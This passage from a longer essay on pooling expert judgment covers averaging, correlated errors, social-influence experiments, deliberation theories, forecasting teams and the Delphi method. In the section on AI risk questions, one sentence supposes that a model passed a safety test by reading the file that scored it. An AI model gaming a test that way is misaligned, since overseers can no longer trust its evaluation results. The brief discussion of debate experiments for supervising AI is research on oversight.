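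Suppose the truth is 12 and three people estimate 6, 10 and 17. Their squared errors are 36, 4 and 25, which average 21.67. The mean estimate is 11, and the squared distances of the three estimates from it are 25, 1 and 36, which average 20.67. The difference between the two averages, 1, is the squared error of the mean estimate.

Because a variance cannot be negative, the mean of the estimates is always at least as accurate as the individual estimates are on average. But some individual estimates can still be more accurate than the mean, and the mean can be badly wrong.

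The identity shows that more diversity means more accuracy only if the members stay as accurate as before, a condition people sometimes overlook when they cite it. If the estimates change to 3, 10 and 20, the variance rises from 20.67 to 48.67, but the average individual error also rises by 28. The mean is still 11, so the group is no more accurate. Extra spread is useful when it comes from people knowing different things rather than guessing more wildly.

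If the original three talk and move their estimates to 10, 11 and 12, the average squared individual error falls from 21.67 to 1.67 and the variance falls from 20.67 to 0.67. The mean is still 11, so its squared error is still 1.

Whether the talk was worthwhile depends on who will use the estimates. If the three are doctors who will each treat their own patients, they should certainly talk, because only the accuracy of each doctor's own estimate matters. If a clerk was going to average their figures anyway, he has gained nothing and may even be worse off, because the spread was his only indication of how wrong the average might be. The usual formula for the standard error of a mean (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of estimates) gives 3.2 for the first set of estimates, which easily covers an error of 1. For the second set it gives 0.6, so the true value is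 now 1.7 standard errors from the average.

Suppose instead that the person who said 17 was the most senior, and the three ended their discussion at 16, 17 and 18. The squared error of the mean would then be 25. But these estimates are as close together as 10, 11 and 12, so an outsider who saw only the final estimates would have no reason to trust one set more than the other.

Three sealed estimates of 10, 11 and 12 would be better evidence. If judges typically miss by about 5 on this sort of question and their errors are independent, three estimates will be that close together only about one time in 25. So this agreement would suggest these judges are more accurate than usual, unless they share a source.

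### How many judges a panel is worth

Sealed envelopes don't rule out a shared source. The cost of sharing one can be worked out if the judges' errors have the same variance, *s*², and any two of them have the same correlation, *r*. The mean of *n* estimates is their sum divided by *n*, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by *n*². The sum contributes *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². The variance of the mean is therefore

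*s*² [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

If the errors of *n* judges each have variance *s*² and are uncorrelated, the variance of their average is *s*²/*n*, so averaging a hundred estimates divides the variance by a hundred. If the errors have a positive correlation *r* with each other, the panel does only as well as a smaller panel of *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent judges, which is called the *effective number of judges*.

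| Correlation between judges' errors | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | 1,000 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of a hundred judges is about as accurate as the average of 3.3 independent ones, and ten judges are equivalent to about 2.7. The effective number of judges can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, because averaging shrinks only the part of each error that is the judge's own, not the part that comes from a shared source such as the earthquake catalogue.

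The psychologist Robin Hogarth, in *A Note on Aggregating Opinions* (1978), concluded that panels of eight to twelve do nearly as well as much larger ones in a wide range of circumstances. Past that size, adding someone who thinks differently usually helps more than adding another similar expert. But the formula depends on an accurate value of *r*, which people rarely know. Finding it requires many questions with known answers, which is why the correlation among AI safety researchers, discussed in a later section, is so hard to estimate.

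Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, allow judges to differ in skill and bias. They find that a crowd improves most on its own members when its judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, so that when some members guess too high the others tend to guess too low. By the formula above, two judges whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 are equivalent to four independent judges. Such pairs are hard to find, and large groups cannot be this negatively correlated. Among ten judges, for example, the pairwise correlations cannot all be below about −0.11.

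Adding a less accurate judge to a panel can improve its average more than adding a better one, if the less accurate judge's errors are less correlated with those of the existing members. Suppose a panel has one judge, whose errors have variance 1. A second judge, equally accurate but trained in the same laboratory, has errors that correlate at 0.8 with the first's. Averaging their estimates gives a variance of 0.9. If the second judge instead had errors with variance 2 that were uncorrelated with the first's, the average would have a variance of 0.75. Panels that choose members by individual reputation can easily miss this.

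As with the misjudged coin, adding judges does not remove a bias that they all share. If every judge tends to miss by *b* in the same direction, the expected squared error of the mean is *b*² plus the variance above. With a bias of 4 and independent errors of variance 25, the expected squared error is 41 for one judge, 16.25 for a hundred and about 16 for a million. The formula treats bias, which recurs on every question, separately from correlated errors, which may be too high on one question and too low on the next. On a single question nobody can tell the two apart.

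Averaging a crowd's estimates may be the best option available even when the crowd is biased. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that averaging is almost always better than picking one member, unless there is a reliable way to identify the best one. They reanalysed a sports betting experiment in which the experimenters had deliberately biased participants by varying the information they gave them. The crowd was not especially accurate, but it still outperformed its individual members.

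### What happened when people saw each other's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (*PNAS*, 2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how a little information about other people's answers affects a crowd's estimates. They recruited 144 students in Zürich and divided them into twelve sessions of twelve. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered six questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders in 2006. They answered each question five times in a row. Each answer within 40 percent of the truth earned money, and closer answers earned more.

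On two of the questions, the students did not see each other's answers between rounds. On two others they saw the group's average answer from the previous round, and on two more they saw everyone's answers from all earlier rounds. They could not talk to each other and gained nothing by agreeing. They rated their confidence after their first and last answers.

The method of averaging made a large difference to the first answers. Most students guessed low and a few guessed enormously high, so the mean estimate of Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the truth was 184. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n estimates, which suits guesses that are wrong by a factor of ten as often as by a few units. It gave 132. Across all the questions, the geometric mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first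 answer in 77 percent of cases, and the ordinary mean in only 21 percent. The geometric mean was still too low on all six questions, by 12 to 55 percent, which looks very much like a shared bias.

When students could see other people's answers, three things happened:

1. The answers converged, but the error of the geometric mean did not change significantly.
2. The truth moved towards the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues sorted the twelve answers and counted how far in from both ends they could go and still have the truth between the two answers that they reached. The most central position scores 6. Seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one point, compared with the questions on which students saw nothing.
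3. The students became more confident.

The title of the paper suggests something worse than this, and later writers have taken it that way. Mavrodiev and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original experiment, say the group's error increased. Lorenz and colleagues report that it fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. They attribute the fall to an accident of the arithmetic. The students saw the ordinary mean, which a few huge guesses had pulled far above most answers. Moving towards it raised the geometric mean, which had started too low.

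Mavrodiev and colleagues simulated this effect with people who each drift towards the ordinary mean but are also drawn back to their first opinion. Guesses of 50, 100 and 800, for example, have a geometric mean of 159 and an ordinary mean of 317. If everyone moves to the ordinary mean, the geometric mean rises to 317 as well. That brings it closer to the truth if the true value is 250, but much further away if it is 150. Mavrodiev and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether influence helps or harms crowds in general, since the answer depends on where the crowd starts.

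The psychologist Simon Farrell objected on different grounds. In *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (2011), he reanalysed the Zürich data and found that individual students became more accurate and earned more money after seeing other people's answers. On this view, their growing confidence was reasonable. In *Reply to Farrell* (2011), Rauhut, Lorenz and their co-authors did not dispute the finding. They pointed out that it follows from Page's identity, because if the group's error stays the same while the spread of answers shrinks, the average individual error must fall by the same amount. They worried instead that a decision-maker outside the group would see several confident experts and assume that the truth lies somewhere among them, a danger they called "collective tunnel vision".

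Both sides are right about the data, but they have different users of it in mind, as with the doctors and the clerk. Lorenz and colleagues' result leaves open whether influence can ever improve the average itself. It also differed from earlier experiments, cited in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), in which people who received statistics or arguments from others made better estimates than people who received nothing.

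### When influence improved the average

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a larger experiment. They recruited 1,360 people online and had them estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar, the calories in a meal or the percentage of people in a photograph wearing hats. Everyone answered three times. In some groups of forty, each person was linked to four others and saw their average answer between rounds. In other groups of forty, one randomly chosen person at the centre saw the average answer of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. A third set of people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

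| | Equal links | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the spread of answers | −43% | −42% |
| Change in the error of the group's mean | −10% | no reliable change |

In the groups with equal links, the average error of the mean fell in 12 of 13 trials, and individual errors fell by 23 percent. People who saw no one else's answers improved by 3 percent individually, but their group means did not improve. In the star groups, the mean moved towards the central person's first guess, which made it more accurate if that guess lay in the direction of the truth and less accurate otherwise.

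To explain the gain, Becker and colleagues used the statistician Morris DeGroot's (1974) model, in which each person's new estimate is a weighted average of her old one and her neighbours'. In this model, the group's mean does not change if everyone has the same number of links and gives the same weight to her own opinion. But the participants gave their own opinions different weights. Those who had started closer to the truth tended to change their answers less, even when Becker and colleagues allowed for how far each person had been from her neighbours.

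Suppose the truth is 12 and three people estimate 11, 13 and 24, for a mean of 16. If the first two hold firm while the third moves halfway to the mean, the estimates become 11, 13 and 20, and the mean falls to 14.67. The mean gets closer to the truth because the more accurate people held firm. This doesn't always happen. With the earlier estimates of 6, 10 and 17, the person who said 10 was closest, but if she held firm while the other two moved halfway to the mean of 11, the mean would fall to 10.83, slightly further from 12. The effect depends on more accurate people generally revising less, across many people and questions.

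*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker's 2018 dissertation, reports a second experiment, in which people forecast financial quantities. Individuals again became more accurate, but the groups only converged on the mean of their first answers. Becker suggests that financial forecasts may be too noisy to show a small gain, or that the groups were already accurate enough at the start. He also argues that the Zürich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size. The gain to individuals is therefore well supported, while the gain to the average is modest and has appeared in only one of his two experiments.

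Researchers still disagree about what determines whether social influence makes a crowd's estimates more accurate. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation, the degree to which a few people hold most of the links, the key property of a network for the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first estimates were distributed. This fits the simulation by Mavrodiev and colleagues. An organiser who doesn't know the truth can seldom tell which way the first estimates lean, but she can control who influences whom. A committee whose members all wait to hear from the chair is much like a star network, in which one central person is linked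 to everyone else.

Even in the groups that gained from influence, everyone wrote down an independent estimate before seeing anything else, and participants shared only numbers. In such an experiment, the seismologist who had dug the trench could influence her neighbours only by not revising her estimate.

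## The argument that experts should deliberate

Defenders of deliberation point out that the seismologist in those experiments had no chance to explain why she wrote 30. They accept that averaging removes scattered error, but they object that an average combines only people's conclusions, and nobody can work back from a conclusion to the evidence behind it.

### Why averaging conclusions does not combine evidence

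In the earlier example of a hidden profile, each of the three members compares two of option A's six merits with all three of option B's and votes for B, the worse option. If A had only two merits in total and every member knew both, each member would again compare two with three and vote for B, this time correctly. The ballots are identical but the right answer differs, so any rule that works only from the ballots must get one case wrong. Weighting the votes doesn't help, and neither does asking members to score the options, because the scores are also identical. The members have to state their facts to tell the cases apart.

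The average of several experts' probabilities can be too close to the base rate when each expert has different evidence. Suppose three experts all start from a base rate of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then finds a piece of evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies her odds by four and gets 4 to 9, or 31 percent, so the mean and median are also 31 percent. That is right if all three found the same piece of evidence. But if they found three independent pieces, someone who had all of them would multiply the odds by four three times and get 64 to 9, or 88 percent.

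A pooling formula can correct for this by pushing the average away from the base rate, on the assumption that the experts know different things. How far to push depends on how much their evidence overlaps, which an organiser can't tell from three estimates of 31 percent. If she has a long record of similar questions, she can work out what correction usually helps. For a new kind of question, she has to ask the experts what they know.

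The philosopher Dang argues that when a panel writing a scientific report can't agree and publishes the majority's view, readers don't see the lines of evidence behind it, which may conflict. Dang recommends publishing a minority report as well.

None of this shows that real groups will combine their evidence. When Stasser and Titus gave group members partial descriptions of the candidates, most groups failed to find the best one. Defenders of deliberation therefore also need to explain when members will share what they know and when the others will take it in.

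### Longino on criticism and objectivity

A group that shares all its facts can still misread them. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino argues that an observation supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. One of her examples is a disagreement about the chipped stones that early humans left behind, which closer study of the stones would not have settled. Anthropologists who thought that men's hunting had driven human evolution took the stones for hunting tools, while others, who gave more weight to women's gathering, took them for tools to dig up and prepare plants.

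Scientists seldom notice an assumption that everyone around them shares, so someone who doesn't share it usually has to point it out. Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of communities, which are more objective the more they expose their assumptions to criticism and change them in response. Ten sealed estimates from people who all assume that men made the tools would agree, and averaging them would leave the assumption in place, just as averaging didn't correct the ten people who misjudged the coin.

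Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* lists the four conditions that Longino thinks a community must meet for criticism to have this effect:

1. it has established venues for criticism;
2. critics appeal to shared, public standards;
3. the community responds to criticism;
4. qualified members have equal intellectual authority.

Longino's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), traces the idea to Mill, Peirce and Popper. Mill thought criticism improves our beliefs and our reasons for them, while Popper thought its purpose was to eliminate false theories.

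Solomon and Longino both call science social, but in different senses. Solomon counts peer pressure, deference and ambition among the influences that a community has to balance. Longino is interested in processes that no one can carry out alone, such as having one's work criticised. In *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, Wray defends her against Solomon and other critics, arguing in part that she is right to treat some social factors differently from others.

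Longino's conditions make her view hard to refute with examples of failed meetings. Kennedy's advisers did not have equal authority, and at least one of them had heard that criticism was unwelcome, so the Bay of Pigs is weak evidence about deliberation as she describes it. But if every bad discussion turns out not to have met the conditions, the theory offers little help to someone deciding whether to call a meeting, because that person needs to know how often real groups satisfy them. King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong, in *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*, describe systematic barriers to inclusive deliberation in science as well as politics. For example, a discussion can be framed from the outset as a clash of opposing positions.

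*What counts as relevant criticism?* (2024) identifies a tension in Longino's account of which critics a community must answer. She wants a community's goals to be open to criticism, but she also says that the community need only respond to criticism that fits those goals. A field could therefore owe no answer to a critic who thinks it is pursuing the wrong goals.

Longino doesn't require everyone to agree in the end. *Should We Aim for Consensus?* argues that a group's conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the group's deliberation, and that a minority too serious to dismiss improves that quality. On this view, demanding near-unanimity worsens scientists' deliberation and makes them less open about their disagreements. Solomon could accept much of this, but she would still doubt that deliberation usually improves the majority's judgment.

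### Tollefsen's reply to Solomon

The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen answered Solomon in *Group Deliberation, Social Cohesion, and Scientific Teamwork* (2006). She considers Longino too optimistic about deliberation and Solomon too pessimistic, and thinks both should look more closely at how scientists work. She focuses on small research teams and grants that some features of groups suppress dissent, but argues that research on group dynamics suggests ways to reduce the effect. Her conclusion is "cautiously optimistic" and applies only to certain scientific settings.

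She treats a research team as a case of joint agency, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman. For Bratman, people who act together not only pursue the same goal but also adjust their plans to each other's and are ready to help each other do their parts. If a team works like this, its members have a reason to welcome objections, because one member's undetected mistake spoils everybody's result. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment, by contrast, met only once, to choose an imaginary student president.

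The evidence on cohesion mostly supports her. She cites a 1994 review by Brian Mullen and Carolyn Copper, *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, which found that cohesive groups perform somewhat better, mainly because of their commitment to the task. In *A Meta-Analysis of Cohesion and Performance* (1995), Stanley Gully, Dennis Devine and David Whitney found a correlation of 0.46 between cohesion and performance when members depended heavily on one another's work, and 0.21 when they didn't. Scientists who share data and an instrument clearly depend on one another. Loyal members may also dissent. The psychologist Dominic Packer proposed in 2008 that people who identify strongly with a group will speak against its norms when they think the norms harm it, and later experiments supported him.

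These findings don't fully support Tollefsen's argument. Mullen and Copper also found that performing well makes a group cohesive more than cohesion makes it perform well, so part of the correlation comes from teams that get on because they are winning. Many of the groups in this research were sports teams or military units, whose performance depends on effort and coordination. A team can be excellent at both and still misinterpret its data. Research teams also have a hierarchy that Bratman's account leaves out. A junior researcher whose next job depends on the head of the laboratory has a strong reason to keep a doubt to herself, however much she cares about the result. Similarly, teams in Flowers's experiment brought up fewer facts when the leader had already announced a view.

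A better defence of Tollefsen divides the work into stages. In *Collaborative Research, Deliberation, and Innovation*, Wray argues that groupthink is a real threat when a team is coming up with alternatives, so members should have time to work alone then. He thinks the team is less prone to groupthink and benefits from discussion when it evaluates the alternatives and decides what to do.

The search for the top quark, the subject of another book that Tollefsen cites, shows what evaluation can involve. In 1994 a collaboration of several hundred physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, published evidence for the particle. One concern was that some of them might have chosen how to select collisions after looking at the data, which can make a chance pattern look like a discovery. Raising this concern required knowing how a colleague had done the analysis, which a vote on whether the top quark existed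 would not have revealed. But such criticism can be hard in a collaboration that large. Longino's encyclopedia entry discusses the philosopher John Hardwig's observation that no participant in a large physics experiment fully understands the evidence for the result. Members have to trust much of one another's work, even if they talk for months.

Tollefsen's reply answers the claim that deliberation in general harms science. It is a weaker reply to the more modest claim that a meeting may not improve on separate judgments, partly because some of the best-known remedies for groupthink, such as having subgroups work apart or the leader stay away, restore some of the independence that Solomon wanted.

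### When good arguments win

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offered an explanation of why discussion succeeds on some questions and fails on others. According to their *argumentative theory of reasoning*, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments. When people produce arguments, they look for support for what they already believe, a tendency called *myside bias*, and settle for weak reasons. They are more demanding about arguments from people who disagree with them. Someone reasoning alone has no one to check her arguments, so she tends to grow more confident in her first answer. When members of a group disagree, each person's bias makes her search hard for arguments for her own side, and the others test what she finds.

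The theory predicts that a group whose members already agree will reason badly, much as a person reasoning alone does, because nobody has a motive to argue against the shared conclusion. This prediction fits the evidence on polarization.

Mercier and Sperber also think that people are less easily swayed by a majority than psychologists used to believe. In *Analytical Democratic Theory*, Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg (2022) cite experiments in which people take account of a majority's size, its competence and whether its members reached their opinions separately. They also reinterpret Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, which Deutsch and Gerard adapted for their own test with lines, and say that practically no one conformed when answering privately. This is a little too strong as a general claim, since some of Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous participants still conformed, but public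 pressure clearly accounted for much of the effect.

The Wason selection task shows how much argument can help. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. Most people miss the 7. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9 percent of students working alone solved the task, compared with 75 percent of groups. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to predict results on this task. Most of them, including specialists, expected discussion to help much less than it does.

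One member who sees why the 7 matters can convince the rest in a sentence. In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out the conditions that make an answer *demonstrable* in this way. The group must share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who haven't solved it must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and whoever has solved it must have the ability, time and motivation to show them. On problems like these, groups often do as well as their best member. *Collective Intelligence* reports that they have done better on some mathematical, logical and induction problems.

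On other questions, a group can argue at length without anyone being able to show that she is right. Hélène Landemore and Scott Page draw a similar distinction in *Deliberation and Disagreement* (2015), arguing that groups should exchange reasons to solve a problem, but that sharing and combining numbers can be the better strategy for making predictions.

### Which AI risk questions have answers that can be shown

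Some of the questions that AI safety researchers discuss meet Laughlin and Ellis's conditions. A researcher who finds a gap in a proof about a training method can point to the line where it occurs. If she suspects that a model passed a safety test by reading the file that scored it, she can show her colleagues the log. A sealed vote would keep her from sharing this evidence, which would be a greater loss if no one else had looked.

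The probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 meets almost none of the conditions. Researchers don't agree on which past events are comparable or how much weight to give theoretical arguments. Nobody has enough information to work out the answer, and a researcher who happened to have the right figure could not prove it to the others. Discussion may then favour whoever is more confident or fluent.

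Many questions fall in between. One is whether the methods that make today's models behave honestly will still work on much more capable ones. Experiments on current models provide some evidence, and one researcher can show another that an experiment was flawed. But researchers can agree about every experiment and still disagree about how far the results extend to systems that don't exist yet.

Large questions often contain smaller ones that people can settle. If a researcher multiplies five conditional probabilities to get a risk of 1 percent, a colleague may be able to show that two of them describe the same obstacle, so she has counted it twice. Correcting this is useful even if the final figure remains a guess. But settling the parts it can check may make a group overconfident about the whole estimate. A later section covers a forecasting tournament in which people argued about such risks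 for months.

When researchers study discussions of questions with no known answer, they often measure something other than accuracy. *Collective Intelligence* describes a measure called argument repertoire, which counts the reasons people can give for their own view and the reasons they think others might have for the opposite one. This count rises after discussion, which is a good sign if it means people understand the disagreement better. However, someone can learn many arguments on both sides and still reach the wrong conclusion.

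### Small groups in a Buenos Aires auditorium

The best-known experimental result in favour of deliberation comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), which reports an experiment with 5,180 audience members at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in 2015. A speaker asked them eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to write down each answer. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

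Navajas and colleagues analysed the 280 groups, or 1,400 people, that handed in complete answers. The average of four group answers had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. Individuals also became more accurate, and their average error was 31 percent lower the second time. A second attempt alone can't explain this improvement, because on the questions that groups had not discussed, averaging the second answers instead of the first reduced error by less than 3 percent.

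The groups also did more than combine their members' numbers. Navajas and colleagues applied seven simple rules to the members' first estimates, including the mean, the median and a mean weighted by confidence, and all seven were less accurate than the groups' own answers. In a second experiment, 100 students rated several descriptions of what they had done, and "we shared arguments and reasoned together" received the highest rating.

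Defenders of averaging can reasonably reply that the gain came from keeping the groups separate. One or two group answers were no better than the average of their members' five or ten first estimates. The benefit appeared only when Navajas and colleagues averaged three or more group answers. Discussion had made the groups' answers less biased, but also more different from one another.

A made-up example shows how this works. Say that before discussion the average of five people has a bias of 10 and a variance of 44 between groups. After discussion, the group answers have a bias of 6 and a variance of 108. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance divided by the number of groups:

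| | One group | Four groups | A very large number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of first estimates | 144 | 111 | 100 |
| Group answers after discussion | 144 | 63 | 36 |

A single group gains nothing from deliberating, because the extra variance cancels out the lower bias. Averaging the judgments of four groups does better than averaging those of any number of people who never talk, because averaging reduces variance but not bias.

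Private answers that people revised after the discussion gave better averages than the groups' agreed answers, though this varied from question to question. Taking those revised answers from people in different groups, rather than from whole groups, cut the error by another 26 percent. Everyone in the experiment wrote down a private answer before the discussion. The experiment therefore supports discussion in small groups followed by averaging across them. It does not support putting all the experts in one room until they agree. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions on which people can easily judge whether an answer is right.

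In a follow-up, *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) give more credit to the discussion itself. They put 500 people into 125 chatrooms of four and recorded what they wrote. This time, single groups did improve, with a normalised error of 0.72 for their agreed answers, against 1.18 for the averages of their members' first estimates.

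The transcripts showed two ways of reaching an answer. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues illustrate them with four people who guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres tall. They could drop the extremes and average the other two to get 350. Or they could ignore their guesses and reason that the tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building with 3.5-metre storeys, which also gives 350. Groups that relied more on the second method tended to be more accurate, but the correlation with error was only −0.20. In a further study, the researchers randomly assigned some groups to break the problem down and others to combine their estimates. Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, describes the advantage of breaking it down as small to medium, at 0.26 standard deviations. The averaged answers of people who broke the problem down alone were less accurate than the answers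 of groups that did so together.

This is some of the best evidence that discussion can improve on even a good pooling formula, because the groups produced estimates that no member had brought to the discussion. However, it is a preprint, and the groups estimated quantities such as the number of steps inside an obelisk, which people can break down into parts whose sizes they roughly know.

### Forecasting teams

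The Good Judgment Project, whose forecasts Satopää and colleagues analysed, tested discussion on harder questions over a much longer period. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported on its first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). They randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to online teams, where members could share information and explain their reasoning. Team members still entered their own probabilities and didn't have to agree. Teams received advice on how to question each other while avoiding groupthink.

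Philip Tetlock, who led the project with Mellers, and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that in the first year team members were on average 23 percent more accurate than people working alone.

A defender of averaging would call this the wrong comparison, because someone with many separate forecasts can average them. Tetlock and Gardner say that ordinary teams beat the average of the crowd by about 10 percent, and that prediction markets, in which nobody has to give reasons, beat ordinary teams by about 20 percent. Satopää and colleagues found that much of the benefit of teams came from reducing noise, which averaging does with little effort. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* found that teammates share some of their errors.

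The fullest comparison is *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), in which Pavel Atanasov and colleagues assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in prediction markets, forecast alone or forecast in teams, on 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the forecasts. But the teams' forecasts beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for over- or underconfidence. The best method combined discussion with a formula, but the formula needed past scores, and there are none for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

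### Judges who hear both sides

Tournament teams choose for themselves what to discuss, so they may never hear the case against a view they share. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a format that guarantees an opponent, to learn how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of an AI model argued for opposite answers to a factual question, and a non-expert judge chose between the answers. The questions concerned ten little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges in each condition started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

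The 507 human judges each took part in one of five conditions, three of which appear in the table below. Carro and colleagues also calculated what panels would have decided by voting on their answers:

| Human judges | Correct at first | Correct after the arguments | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate and judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Questioned one AI adviser who argued for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
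| Read a debate, then discussed it in a small group | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Majority vote of judges who read a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Judges who read a debate changed their minds in the right direction, and those who heard only one side didn't. This fits Mercier and Sperber's theory, since each AI debater looked only for arguments on its own side and left the judge to evaluate them. But the gain is smaller than it looks, because there were only two possible answers, and judges who were confidently wrong would move towards 50 percent if the debate merely made them unsure. With about a hundred judges in each condition, 57.6 percent is not reliably better than guessing.

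After reading a debate, judges talked in small groups for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, but their accuracy stayed the same. Voting gave the highest scores, as a defender of averaging would expect, although Carro and colleagues got these figures by reanalysing answers from the other conditions. Reading opposing arguments seems to have helped the judges, but talking to one another afterwards gave no benefit beyond what a vote could provide.

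Carro and colleagues ran similar tests with weaker AI models as judges, instructing them to hold either a true or a false general belief. In panels of three copies of the same model, having to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Judges in the minority were much more likely than others to give way, whether or not they were right. When consensus wasn't required, minority judges gave up a correct answer 26 percent of the time and a wrong answer 18 percent of the time.

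Panels of seven that mixed different models behaved more as Longino would hope. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58 to 64 percent, and judges in the minority gave up wrong answers 28 percent of the time and correct answers 11 percent of the time. Discussion did not improve the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of one model.

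## Procedures that put private judgment before discussion

Everyone in the Buenos Aires auditorium wrote down a private estimate before talking to anyone. A panel that does this can still hold a discussion afterwards, and it has a record of what its members thought alone, which it could not recover if they had talked first. This is the main argument for a third position, that the order of the steps matters more than the choice between talking and averaging.

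Since the 1950s, researchers have built this order into several fixed procedures for collecting expert estimates, a practice called *structured elicitation*. The four best known all start with private estimates but differ in what the experts learn next and in how the organisers reach a final answer.

| Procedure | What experts learn after their private estimates | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous estimates, ideally with reasons, over several rounds | Mean or median of the last round |
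| IDEA | Each other's estimates, then a discussion | Average of second private estimates |
| Cooke's classical model | Usually nothing | Average weighted by scores on test questions |
| Sheffield framework | Each other's estimates, then a discussion | A distribution that the group agrees on |

### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed the Delphi method to get better forecasts than an ordinary meeting would. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list four features that a Delphi study must have: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical average at the end.

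Suppose the ten seismologists took part in a Delphi survey. Each fills in a questionnaire alone, so no cascade can start. The organiser reports that the median is 2 percent and the middle half of the answers runs from 1 to 4 percent. In the classical version she also asks anyone outside that range to explain why, so the woman who wrote 30 has to describe her trench. The others read her account without her name on it, which should reduce the influence of seniority, though in a small field they may well guess who dug the trench. They then answer again, and can change their minds without embarrassment. After the last round the organiser takes the mean or median, which cancels much of the remaining random error.

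Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi was more accurate than the plain average of separate estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties. The comparison with averaging is weaker than it looks, because only five of the twelve favorable studies found a significant gain in accuracy, and two of those five may describe the same data. In another five, Delphi was more accurate more often than not, or by a margin that could be due to chance. In the last two, it helped only with certain questions or certain panels. A count of studies also doesn't show how large the gains were.

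Most of these experiments tested students, sometimes on questions such as the diameter of Jupiter, so they may understate what real experts can gain. In a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow, naval personnel and staff of a computing company became more accurate over successive rounds on questions from their own fields, but less accurate on other questions.

The accuracy of the final answers seems to depend heavily on what the organiser sends back between rounds. When researchers returned only a mean or median, panels often did no better than people who answered the same questions again, and sometimes did worse. In their own experiment, Rowe and Wright had some people answer again with no feedback, showed others the group's averages, and showed a third set the reasons people gave. Those who saw reasons changed their answers least, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth. Those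 who saw averages made larger changes, which did not tend to improve their accuracy. Similarly, the Zürich students' answers converged without making the group's estimate reliably better.

Delphi panels usually converge, and organisers can easily mistake this for progress. In a RAND study that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Over five rounds their answers narrowed from between 50 and 5,000 bombs to between 167 and 360, but nobody could check whether the true number lay in the narrower range. Rowe and Wright advise stopping when the answers settle, usually after about three rounds, even if they settle far apart. Further rounds only put pressure on experts with good grounds for disagreeing to give way.

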